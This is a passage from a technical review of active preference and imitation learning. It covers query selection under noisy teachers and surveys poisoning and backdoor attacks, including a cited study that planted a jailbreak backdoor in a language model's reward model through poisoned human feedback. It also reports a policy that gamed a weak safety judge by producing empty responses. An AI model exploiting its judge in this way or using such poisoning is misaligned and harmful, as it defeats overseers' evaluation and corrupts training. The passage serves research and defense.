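This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra parameters, β and γ. At β = 0 the teacher answers at random, and as β grows it picks the better clip more reliably. A γ below 1 gives more weight to later steps. With γ = 0.9 and clips of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65 percent of the weight.

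Lee and colleagues start from a perfect teacher and introduce one fault at a time.

| Teacher | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random by the formula, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10 percent of its answers |
| Skip | Declines if neither clip earns a tenth of the current policy's average for that many steps |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if they differ by less than that amount |
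| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9 |

Stoc and Mistake roughly match the two kinds of label noise that Uy compared in classifiers. Mistake is wrong equally often on every pair. Stoc is wrong 38 percent of the time if the clips' rewards differ by 0.5, and less than 1 percent of the time if they differ by 5. A learner that seeks pairs with close rewards will therefore get a larger share of wrong answers from Stoc than one that draws pairs at random, but about the same share from Mistake.

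Lee and colleagues score a policy learned from preferences by its normalized return, which is its true return divided by the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward. For the arm tasks, they report success rates instead.

B-Pref tested two learners, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. PEBBLE first explores without any goal, so that its early queries show varied behavior. It also reuses old experience, rescoring it whenever the reward model changes. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method for learning from human preferences. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model to predict an answer with 95 percent confidence instead of 100, hardly helped.

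All the learners in this comparison of teachers chose their queries by ensemble disagreement. The comparison therefore shows that wrong answers hurt an active learner, but not whether they hurt it more than they would hurt a learner that chose queries at random.

On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. This is probably because the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which trains the reward model to separate behaviors that hardly differ.

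### Uncertain pairs and tied answers

Lee and colleagues also compared query rules for PEBBLE on Quadruped. Two rules pick pairs by uncertainty, measured either by disagreement among three reward models or by the entropy of a single model's prediction. Another picks pairs that differ from one another, and two hybrids combine uncertainty with this diversity. The uncertainty rules gave the best policies. The diversity rule did no better than picking pairs uniformly at random, and it took longer to compute.

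With the Equal teacher and a budget of 2,000 queries, uncertainty sampling produced a larger share of ties than the other rules, as one would expect if uncertain pairs are often close. It still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information. Even a tie can be informative if the reward models disagreed about the pair. If they all predicted a tie, the query was wasted, but such queries evidently did not cancel the gain.

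The Equal teacher never gives a false answer, so a tie may waste a query but cannot mislead the learner. A teacher like Stoc would answer many of the same close pairs wrongly. The trade-off between sample efficiency and robustness depends on whether uncertainty sampling keeps its advantage despite those wrong answers, which the result with ties does not show.

B-Pref was also not designed to test robustness to disturbance. Lee and colleagues say they did not explore in depth the use of a learned reward in an environment with different dynamics or starting positions.

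### Filtering out suspect answers

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to PEBBLE that checks each of the teacher's answers against the reward model's prediction. If the model gives probability p to the teacher's answer, its loss on that answer is −ln p, which is large when the answer contradicts a confident prediction. Neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors, so a large loss suggests that the teacher was wrong.

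The cutoff comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct answer is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong answer is therefore at least

$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If ρ is 0.2, correct answers have a loss of at most 0.2 and wrong ones at least 1.7, so the two are easy to separate.

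In practice the learner does not know which answers are correct. RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the answers it trusted in the previous update, and adds a tolerance that shrinks during training. It trains only on answers whose loss is below the cutoff, except that it also reverses and trains on answers to which the model gives a probability of less than 1 in 1,000.

On two of the tasks, the cutoff settled at 0.97 (Walker) and 0.71 (Button Press), which correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49. Late in training on Button Press, RIME therefore ignored almost every answer that contradicted its own reward model. This is sensible if the model is mostly right, but if it has gone wrong early, RIME will reject the answers that could correct it. Early corruption poses a similar danger for RobustCAL, although RIME keeps the rejected answers and checks them again at each update. RIME also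 reduces the risk with a warm start, which trains the reward model to predict the novelty of states before the first query so that it doesn't begin with random values.

The filter is of little use on the pairs that uncertainty sampling selects. If the model gives both answers a probability of one half, each has a loss of 0.69, just below the cutoff, so RIME accepts whichever answer the teacher gives. It can detect a mistake only after training on other answers has moved the model's prediction for that pair away from one half.

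### What happens to efficient methods when answers are wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks with the Mistake teacher, at five error rates up to 30 percent. They also compared RIME with methods designed to need fewer queries than PEBBLE. One of these, MRN, adjusts the reward model based on how that model affects the policy's estimates of future reward. The table gives the score with a perfect teacher and then the average over the five error rates, for the four tasks for which they report both.

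| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 877 / 692 | 914 / 537 | 959 / 838 |
| Quadruped (return) | 620 / 209 | 683 / 140 | 678 / 416 |
| Button Press (success, percent) | 100 / 50 | 100 / 43 | 100 / 86 |
| Hammer (success, percent) | 37 / 26 | 67 / 6 | 56 / 42 |

MRN did at least as well as PEBBLE on all four tasks when answers were correct, but worse on all four when answers were wrong. SURF and RUNE, two other methods designed to save queries, also did worse than PEBBLE on every task when answers were wrong. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing efficiency makes learners rely too heavily on the quality of the answers.

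The strong form of the trade-off predicts this pattern, but the choice of queries cannot explain it, because every method in the study chose its queries by ensemble disagreement. The difference must come from how the methods use the answers. A false answer does more harm to a method that infers more from each answer. In the theory of adversarial preferences, a similar trade-off arises from how much weight the learner gives each answer.

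The scores vary widely between runs. On Hammer with a perfect teacher, MRN leads by 30 points, but the standard deviations over five runs are 40 and 45, so the reversal on that task is uncertain. The evidence for RIME is more convincing, because under noise it beats PEBBLE on five of the six tasks and is level with it on the sixth, a running robot. RIME also performs about as well as the others when the answers are correct, so its robustness didn't reduce its efficiency here.

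Cheng and colleagues use the phrase "trade-off between sample efficiency and robustness" to mean that RIME needs more answers when more of them are wrong. On Walker with 500 queries, its return was 909 at an error rate of 10 percent, 806 at 20 percent and 493 at 30 percent. Doubling the queries at 30 percent raised the return only to 741. This is unsurprising, because the earlier estimate for majority votes implies that an error rate of 30 percent requires about four times as many answers as one of 10 percent. A learner with random queries would also need more answers, so these figures measure the effect of noise, not the effect of choosing queries. The averages in the table understate the harm from noise, because the main experiments allowed at least twice as many queries at error rates of 20 percent or more, and the extra queries offset some of the harm.

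Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student compared clips for RIME and PEBBLE in mixed order, without knowing which program had produced them, and each program received 100 answers. Nearly 40 percent of the answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

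Oddly, RIME coped with 40 percent errors from people, although 30 percent errors from a program hurt it badly. The difference in task may fully explain this. Or the students may have erred mostly on clips of similar quality, where a wrong answer distorts the reward only a little, while the Mistake teacher also reverses obvious cases. Some of the students' "errors" may also reflect a different idea of a good backflip from the experts', since the students knew only the goal. Cheng and colleagues say that simulated noise needs to be closer to the noise in human preferences.

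### When random pairs are almost as good

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit from choosing pairs than B-Pref's results might suggest. LEMUR trains robots for several teachers with conflicting preferences. For a simulated running robot, one teacher prefers speed and the other a slow gait that saves energy. The learner fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers and trains six policies, each a different compromise between the teachers' preferences.

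LEMUR normally shows each teacher pairs of clips drawn uniformly at random. In one test on the running robot, Adikari and colleagues replaced this with an entropy rule, which drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept the most uncertain ones. The entropy rule did slightly better throughout training, but uniform sampling still achieved most of the possible return. Clip length mattered more. With 300 queries per teacher, clips of 50 steps led to better final policies than clips of 35 steps or a single step.

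The candidate pool may explain why selection helped so little. LEMUR draws all its queries from 100,000 steps that the robot collected during an initial period of exploration, when its only aim was to reach unfamiliar states. Comparing almost any two clips from such a varied pool may improve the reward model. The task also leaves little room for improvement, since even 260 queries per teacher were enough to produce adequate policies.

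Adikari and colleagues also reversed up to 15 percent of the answers. LEMUR's policies remained fairly good, while those of a competing method that pools all teachers' answers in one reward model got worse. This experiment did not compare query rules, so it does not show the gap between them at each noise level. But if a rule has only a small advantage when the answers are correct, a user who distrusts the teacher loses little by querying at random instead.

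### Choosing pairs for a language model

When the policy is a language model, another model often replaces the person who compares its responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares chosen and random pairs in this setting. It uses online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better response in a selected pair, and an update makes that response more probable relative to the other. The updated policy then writes the next responses.

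DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward that it computes from the policy itself. If π is the current policy and π₀ the policy before DPO, the implicit reward of response y to prompt x is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where β now controls how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. The loss on a comparison is −ln of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's choice.

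The query rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's own responses have the highest entropy. Among the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs whose implicit rewards differ most. The random baseline uses the same number of labeled pairs.

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful, or follow general instructions. The judges included DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Beaver, which specializes in safety; Skywork, a stronger reward model; and three versions of GPT-5. For each trained policy, the researchers measured how often the judge preferred its responses to the starting model's, and how much the policy's accuracy on standard benchmarks changed.

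Chosen pairs did not consistently yield a higher win rate than random pairs. Random pairs had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, though many of the differences are small and each average covers only three runs. They also had the higher average in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. With the full GPT-5, for example, a policy trained on random pairs beat its starting model 54.7 percent of the time, while one trained on chosen pairs did so 49.0 percent of the time and so apparently had not improved.

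Choosing queries was also slow. One cycle of generating responses, selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the query rule and 9 seconds without it. Oh and colleagues treat this as a strong reason against active selection, which it is if the judge is a program that answers almost instantly. But if people needed a minute for each comparison, a batch of 64 would take over an hour of their time, and three extra minutes of computing would be negligible if the rule saved even a few answers, which it did not do in this experiment.

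### A weak judge as a flawed teacher

The benchmark accuracy results look quite different on harmlessness. The table gives the average change in percentage points for random pairs, then for chosen pairs.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.06 / 1.18 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Skywork | 0.20 / −0.78 | 1.18 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.23 |
| Beaver | −1.25 / −0.37 | 0.02 / −0.58 | −9.55 / 0.06 |
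| DeBERTa | −11.54 / −0.88 | −5.33 / −2.07 | −12.35 / −0.39 |

Gemma-2B lost 9.55 points under the Beaver judge and 12.35 under DeBERTa with random pairs, but almost nothing with chosen pairs. Its average win rate was also higher with chosen pairs, at 76 percent compared with 55 percent under Beaver, and 97 percent compared with 79 percent under DeBERTa.

Training against a weak judge resembles learning from a teacher who makes mistakes, because in both cases the policy learns from answers that differ from what its designers want. The Mistake teacher's errors are unrelated to the content of the clips, so they partly cancel out over many answers. A weak judge, however, consistently overrates particular kinds of response. Each update makes those responses more common, so the judge evaluates more of the cases it gets wrong. Its error rate can therefore rise during training, even though the judge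 itself never changes.

In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the policy's average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. From step 500 on, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge preferred the trained policy to the starting model more than 70 percent of the time. The judge was built for safety and may have preferred empty responses because they cannot be harmful. The problem could not be detected from the win rate because the same judge supplied the faulty answers and did the scoring.

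RIME's filter would probably miss errors of this kind because they follow a pattern, so the learner's own model soon predicts them and they no longer look suspicious. Limiting the weight of each answer, as the adversarial preference algorithms do, would not help much either, because their guarantees cover a limited number of false answers and a biased judge keeps giving more.

The result on Gemma-2B goes against the trade-off, since active selection protected the policy best where the teacher was worst, but it rests on only three runs. The average loss of 9.55 points has a standard deviation of 15.90. Two policies that barely changed and a third that lost 28 points would give about these figures, so the average describes an occasional collapse rather than a typical loss.

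Such collapses also happened with chosen pairs. In general instruction following, Gemma-2B under the Skywork judge lost 9.63 points with random pairs and 9.40 with chosen ones, while Llama-3.2-3B under DeBERTa gained 1.11 points with random pairs and lost 9.42 with chosen ones. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six with random pairs and in three with chosen pairs. The large standard deviations suggest that each of these averages reflects one collapsed run. If so, random pairs led to six collapses in 81 runs and chosen pairs to three in 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

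Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce the variation between runs when training is fragile, without making training more efficient. This fits the harmlessness results but not those for instruction following. It is also unclear why pairs with a large difference in implicit reward should protect a policy from a biased judge.

### Savings on recorded human preferences

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach a more favorable conclusion about active selection. They train a reward model rather than a policy. The learner chooses queries from a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses, and tries to predict the preferred response in every pair from as few answers as possible.

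Their practical rule looks for pairs whose winner is still in doubt. For each pair, let m be the estimated difference in reward between the two responses, and let w be the uncertainty of that estimate, so that the true difference probably lies between m − w and m + w. If this range excludes zero, the learner already knows which response is better. The rule queries the pair with the largest value of

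$$w - |m|.$$

Suppose one pair has an estimate m = 3 with uncertainty w = 2, a second has m = 0.5 and w = 1, and a third has m = 0.1 and w = 0.2. Classical experimental design queries the first pair to reduce the largest uncertainty, although that pair's winner is clear. Uncertainty sampling queries the third because its estimate is closest to zero, although that estimate is already precise. Zhao and Jun's rule queries the second. RAVIOLI, the selective imitation learner, uses the same comparison and queries the teacher only if |m| is no larger than w.

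An example in the paper shows how many answers this can save. Of d unrelated pairs, all but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. A rule that uses only w spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it repeats queries on pairs that are already settled. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000.

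Many of the rule's queries get answers that are close to coin tosses. At a reward difference of 0.1, a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks the better response only 52.5 percent of the time. The learner can tolerate this because its estimate of w accounts for how little information each such answer provides. But this assumes that the teacher follows the formula, and a person with a consistent bias would make the learner more certain of a wrong value of w.

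Zhao and Jun present a second algorithm and prove that its main term is close to the best possible as long as no preference is too lopsided. The algorithm finally asks all its chosen questions again and fits the reward model to the new answers alone, because its confidence bound holds only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. This roughly doubles the work and requires a teacher whose second answer is independent of the first.

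Zhao and Jun tested the practical rule on Anthropic's human preference data for training helpful and harmless assistants. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, adding 50 new answers per round. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. Rules that depend only on w started well but then fell behind because they don't use the answers.

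### Why the two language-model results can both be right

The two studies tested almost opposite query rules. Oh and colleagues' rule picks pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, whose outcomes the policy already predicts most confidently. Zhao and Jun's rule would avoid most of these pairs. The size of a DPO update is proportional to the probability the policy gave to the answer the judge did not choose. This probability is one half when two responses have equal implicit reward, but only 5 percent when their rewards differ by 3 and the judge agrees with the prediction. Confident pairs therefore teach the policy little unless the judge contradicts it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active method.

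The measures of success differ too. Zhao and Jun count how often the reward model predicts the recorded preference, so a mistake about two nearly equal responses counts as much as a mistake about a good and a terrible one. But a policy loses little by giving the slightly worse of two good responses, so some of the accuracy gained from close pairs may not improve the policy. On Quadruped, uncertain pairs did lead to better policies, so the policy can still benefit.

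Zhao and Jun partly tested this. They had another language model write eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, let the trained reward model pick one, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. They report that their rule improved on the baselines here too. But picking from eight ready-made responses is a much easier test of the reward model than training a policy against it, because a policy in training can find responses that the reward model overrates. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects a language model trained with it.

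A third difference is how much information about preferences the learner starts with. Zhao and Jun's linear layer starts with none and has to learn from old responses that other systems wrote. The policies in the DPO experiments had already trained on preferred responses, and they generated new ones in every round, so even a random pair showed the judge something the current policy does. Oh and colleagues think this is why random pairs were so hard to beat. It would also help explain the small gain in LEMUR, where the pool was already varied before the first query.

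Zhao and Jun's human labels contain errors at a single unknown rate, so their results show the rule's advantage at only one level of noise. The DPO experiments varied the quality of the judge, but the rule they tested had no consistent advantage even with the best judge, so they can't confirm the trade-off or rule it out.

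## Attacks on the data, the teacher and the trained policy

An attacker can interfere with an active learner at three points: the pool it draws queries from, the teacher's answers, and the observations that reach the trained policy. False answers test robustness to an unreliable teacher, and altered observations test robustness to disturbance. An attack on the pool controls what the learner asks about. It fits neither category, because the teacher may answer every query correctly and the test conditions may be normal.

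### Planting cases that the learner will query

Suppose an attacker plants 10 of the 1,000 pictures in a pool, and the learner can label 50 of them. Random sampling picks each picture with probability 5 percent, so the learner labels an average of 0.5 planted pictures, and the attacker can raise that number only by planting more. If the learner instead queries the 50 pictures it is most uncertain about, and the attacker can make all 10 look uncertain enough, all 10 enter the training set and make up 20 percent of the labels.

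*Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) described an attack of this kind. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) objects that the attack seems to rely on the teacher mislabeling the planted cases, and that it assumes the attacker knows the true distribution of the data. The 2017 paper's own experiment drops both assumptions. A linear classifier makes one query at a time, and before each query the attacker adds a borderline case expected to teach the classifier as little as possible. The attacker sees everything the learner sees, but the teacher labels honestly.

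Averaged over 10 trials on handwritten 5s and 6s, uncertainty sampling was the best strategy without the attack. Under attack it was the worst, because it queried the planted case every time. Random sampling performed well under attack but poorly without it.

Mixing two query rules avoided most of the problem. Before each query, the learner chose at random between uncertainty sampling and expected utility, a rule that picks the case likely to improve the classifier most. When the learner used expected utility for 75 percent of its queries, the error fell quickly and steadily under attack. Without the attack, all the mixtures did about equally well. With expected utility alone, the learner improved fastest at first but settled on a worse boundary. The successful mixtures did not rely on random queries, so the result does not show that mixing in random queries would work as well. The attacker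 also picked the cases with the lowest expected utility, which makes that rule an ideal defense against this attack. Miller, Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the mixture.

On a simpler artificial problem with two features, the attack did harm only for about the first 15 queries. By then the boundary was nearly right, and correct labels for points close to it may have helped. Whether the advantage reverses can depend on the number of queries as well as on the attack. Some of the planted digits were also a 5 and a 6 superimposed. The teacher was a program that had to choose one of the two. A person could have refused to answer, which would have wasted a query without misleading the classifier.

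An attacker does not always need to see the learner's current model. Some learners use a fixed, public pretrained network to turn pictures into features, and train only a small classifier on top. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) made nearly invisible changes to pictures of quite different things so that the public network gave them the same features. Because these pictures share features but have different correct labels, the classifier stays uncertain about all of them.

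Müller and Böttinger planted 500 of these in a pool of about 4,000 pictures in ten classes. A learner that queried the 500 pictures with the highest entropy picked all the planted ones, whereas random sampling would have picked about 63. Accuracy ended at 35 percent instead of 86. Much of that loss may come from the wasted queries, which left the learner with only the 20 ordinary labels it had started with. Müller and Böttinger did not train a classifier on random queries, but it would have had more than 400 useful labels. With a two-layer classifier instead of a one-layer one, accuracy fell only from 84 to 70 percent, although the learner still queried 86 percent of the planted pictures.

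Retraining the public network along with the classifier removed the effect, but this takes many more labels than an active learner has at the start. A query rule that avoids near-duplicates might also resist the attack, since the planted pictures are indistinguishable to the classifier, but Müller and Böttinger tested only the entropy rule.

### Backdoors

An attacker may prefer a backdoor, which lets a classifier work normally until a hidden pattern, or trigger, appears that it has learned to associate with one class. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, planted correctly labeled pictures that contained a faint trigger and on which the current model's predictions were uncertain. The model had already learned its task and was adapting to a pool of distorted pictures that it misclassified, querying 1 percent of the pool in each of ten rounds.

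The study includes random selection. For the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the table gives the percentage of triggered test pictures that the final model assigned to the attacker's class. Margin picks the pictures with the smallest gap in probability between the two most probable classes, and least confidence picks those whose most probable class has the lowest probability.

| Data set, planted share of the pool | Random | Margin | Entropy | Least confidence |
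|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 percent | 16 | 30 | 44 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 percent | 20 | 38 | 48 | 52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 percent | 18 | 22 | 29 | 34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 percent | 22 | 27 | 34 | 35 |
| SVHN, 0.5 percent | 65 | 77 | 93 | 88 |
| SVHN, 1.0 percent | 84 | 91 | 94 | 94 |

The paper's headline figure of 94 percent comes from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the attacker already reached 84 percent under random selection. The query rule mattered much more on CIFAR-10. When planted pictures made up 0.5 percent of the pool, the entropy rule queried 89 percent of them and random selection queried 9 percent. Planted pictures made up about 4.5 percent of the labels under the entropy rule and 0.4 percent under random selection. The margin rule queried only 36 percent of the planted pictures, probably because the attacker had designed them to have high entropy.

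On CIFAR-10, however, this extra vulnerability did not come with higher accuracy. With 0.5 percent planted, the final model correctly classified 55 percent of the clean pictures in the pool under the entropy rule and 58 percent under random selection. The Fashion-MNIST results fit the trade-off better, since the entropy rule was 2 points more accurate and the attack succeeded 11 points more often. Small differences on SVHN mean little, because the figure for random selection at 0.5 percent varied between 51 and 74 when the planted pictures were changed to look more uncertain, which should not affect random selection.

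The attack also requires detailed knowledge of the model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the pictures with a model whose design or starting weights differed from the target's, the attack did no better against the uncertainty rules than against random selection. Pictures that make one model uncertain often do not make another uncertain. Even when the attacker had full access to the current model, nearly all the planted pictures that the entropy rule queried were in its first batch, before retraining changed the model. A private model that changes after each round is therefore harder to steer than one that relies on a fixed public network.

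For a policy, the pool is usually the set of states it visits, so an attacker would have to change the robot's surroundings or add recordings to a shared collection. Gao and colleagues note that ThriftyDAgger's effectiveness depends on how accurately it estimates novelty and risk. An attacker might use up the supervisor's time with strange but harmless scenes, or make a dangerous scene look familiar so that the robot doesn't ask for help. Nobody appears to have published an attack on ThriftyDAgger, DAgger or any other imitation learner that gathers labels on the states it visits.

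### False answers

The closest published attack is on preference learners that collect feedback as they train. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker can steer such a learner to a bad policy of the attacker's choosing by corrupting a small amount of feedback. They also give a learner that withstands any attacker whose total corruption is limited. Their attack does not exploit a rule for choosing queries.

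*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) finds that caution about rare bad outcomes can make a learner more sensitive to false answers. Like EffAcTS, the learner maximizes an average over the worst cases, here the worst share α of episodes. In the paper's bound on lost reward, the term for ordinary noise grows by a factor of 1/√α and the term for false answers by 1/α. For the worst tenth of episodes, these factors are about 3 and 10. False answers have this effect because one about those rare episodes counts up to ten times as much as it would in an ordinary average. Training a policy to withstand disturbances could therefore make it less robust to false answers from the teacher, although an upper bound does not prove that it must.

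Ni and Lai reduce the influence of answers about poorly understood comparisons, as RCDB does. In a small simulated task with 20 false answers in 6,000 episodes, their learner lost about half as much reward under each of four attacks as a protected learner that weighted all answers equally. A learner with no protection sometimes lost less reward than the protected ones, but with enough false answers, the unprotected learner's range of plausible rewards no longer contained the true one. All of these learners asked for one comparison per episode, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing comparisons increases the danger from attacks.

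According to the overview in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker can steer a policy trained on fixed data toward a target by reversing a small, carefully chosen set of answers, while an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them. A corrupted reward model does not always produce a corrupted policy. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), altering 0.5 percent of the annotations was enough to corrupt a language model's reward model, but the backdoor survived policy training only at higher rates, which the paper describes as probably impractical. A query rule that raised the poisoned share tenfold, as the entropy rule did on CIFAR-10, might let the backdoor survive from a lower starting rate, but this is a conjecture because the language-model study had no query rule.

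### Attacks on policies trained from recordings

Researchers have studied attacks on behavior cloning more than attacks on active imitation. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five cloning methods on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a soda can to another bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). The attacker computes one faint pattern in advance and adds it to every camera image during the test. The pattern can change each color value by at most a sixteenth of the full range. The table gives success rates in percent, first without the pattern and then with it, each from 150 attempts.

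| Method | How it chooses an action | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | Predicts it directly | 97 / 7 | 76 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | Uses a memory of earlier states and allows several likely actions | 95 / 0 | 90 / 5 | 51 / 0 |
| IBC | Scores many candidates and takes the best | 76 / 69 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Diffusion Policy | Starts from noise and refines it step by step | 100 / 47 | 97 / 0 | 96 / 1 |
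| VQ-BeT | Predicts codes that stand for short action sequences | 100 / 41 | 97 / 1 | 59 / 2 |

IBC was the only method that lost little on Lift. Its results on the other two tasks were also steady, but they don't show robustness because it almost never succeeded on those tasks even without the attack. The Lift figures for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, 47 and 41 percent, are uncertain, with standard deviations of about 35 points over three runs.

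Random noise of the same size did far less damage in most cases, so the policies failed because of the particular pattern rather than a slight loss of image quality. An attacker may not need the policy's parameters. On the soda-can task, a pattern computed for one Diffusion Policy reduced separately trained vanilla BC policies to a 1 percent success rate, compared with 72 percent under random noise. VQ-BeT fell from 93 to 50 percent. On the easier cube task, transferred patterns had little effect on most methods.

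*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on the demonstrations instead. The demonstrations came from a program driving a simulated racing car, and the policy learned from them to choose among five actions, including accelerating, based on camera images. The attacker put a small red patch on 5 percent of the images in which the program accelerated, or 2.31 percent of all the data, and left every action label unchanged. When the patch later appeared, the policy accelerated 96 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, the two policies earned almost the same reward, 839 and 841, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor.

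Timing made a large difference. An attacker who could show the red patch 100 times per run lowered the average reward from 833 to 795 by showing it at random moments, and to −4,732 by choosing the moments. The latter average has a standard error of 1,179 over 100 runs, so a few runs with very low rewards probably account for much of the drop. A less conspicuous patch of gray noise, shown at chosen moments, lowered the reward from 858 to 577.

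The attacker chose moments when the policy was almost certain that it should do something other than accelerate, such as turn in a sharp bend. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes these as moments of high uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling would rarely query such states, so it might miss some of the states where a forced mistake does the most damage, though the experiment did not test this.

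*Divide and Repair* (2023) examined attacks that alter an expert's demonstrations, although the later paper is presented as the first study of poisoned demonstrations in imitation learning. The later paper shows that an attacker can succeed without changing any recorded actions.

The policies in both 2025 studies learned from fixed recordings, so the results show that cloned policies are vulnerable but not whether active querying would make them more vulnerable. Adding the same pattern to the camera images of policies trained on chosen and on random queries might not answer this either, because both might fail on nearly every attempt, as image classifiers did under ordinary training.

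### What defenses cost

Randomizing the query rule limits how many queries an attacker can predict. Suppose the learner makes a share p of its queries at random and chooses the remaining 1 − p by uncertainty sampling. If an attacker plants a new case before every query, planted cases then make up at most roughly 1 − p of the labels. In the worst case, where the learner gains nothing from the random queries, it needs 1/(1 − p) times as many queries in total, or twice as many when p is one half. The actual increase should be smaller, because random labels are also informative.

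Mixing in random queries is less effective against a small number of planted cases. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, planted pictures made up as little as 0.5 percent of the pool, and the first round of queries covered 1 percent, so even if half of those queries had been random, the other half could have included every planted picture. A learner could instead draw cases with a probability that rises gradually with uncertainty, which would select fewer planted cases but also weaken the preference for informative ones. Zhi and colleagues suggest randomizing the selection rule or combining several, but tested neither.

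Another defense is to check whether new labels make the model worse. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes comparing accuracy on a trusted set of cases with and without the suspect data. Labels for the trusted set come out of the same budget. This check may catch attacks that lower accuracy, but it would probably miss the backdoors described above, because the affected models performed normally on clean inputs.

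Repeating queries helps when an attacker controls some of the teachers. Suppose 10 percent of the teachers always lie, the rest are always right, and each query goes to three teachers drawn at random. The majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single teacher, but this takes three times as many answers. Repetition doesn't help against planted cases with correct labels, since every repetition returns the same correct answer.

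The learner can also test its teachers with questions that have known answers. If a teacher lies in a random 5 percent of answers, the learner needs 59 such questions for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one lie, and these questions provide no new information about the task. A teacher who lies only about one kind of state will pass unless the test includes that kind. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) presents a method that avoids extra queries by identifying outliers among the answers already collected. Its guarantee requires the number of false answers to grow more slowly than the total number of answers, so it does not cover a teacher who keeps lying 5 percent of the time.

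Some active learners choose which teacher to ask as well as which question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of preference learning, describes methods that estimate each annotator's reliability and send queries to those whose expertise should be most useful. This saves queries when annotators differ in skill. But a dishonest annotator could answer truthfully until the learner trusts them, then lie about the important comparisons they receive.

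## How to test whether faster learning costs robustness

A test of the trade-off needs both a random baseline and a disturbance, and most robot experiments on query rules have lacked one or the other. In a hypothetical test, two learners each get 200 queries to learn to put mugs on a shelf. One chooses its queries, and the other draws them at random from the states its own policy visits. The experimenter then measures both learners' success rates on a steady table and on a shaking one.

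| Learner | Steady table | Shaking table | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Whether the active learner's policy is less robust than the random learner's depends on the measure. Shaking the table lowers the active learner's success rate more, both in percentage points and proportionally (by 25 percent, compared with 17 percent for the random learner). But its policy still succeeds slightly more often on the shaking table, so it is the better choice for a user who has to pick one of the two.

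The difference-in-differences measures how much of the active learner's lead the disturbance removes. With G for that lead, as before,

$$\Delta(n,d) = G(n,d) - G(n,0),$$

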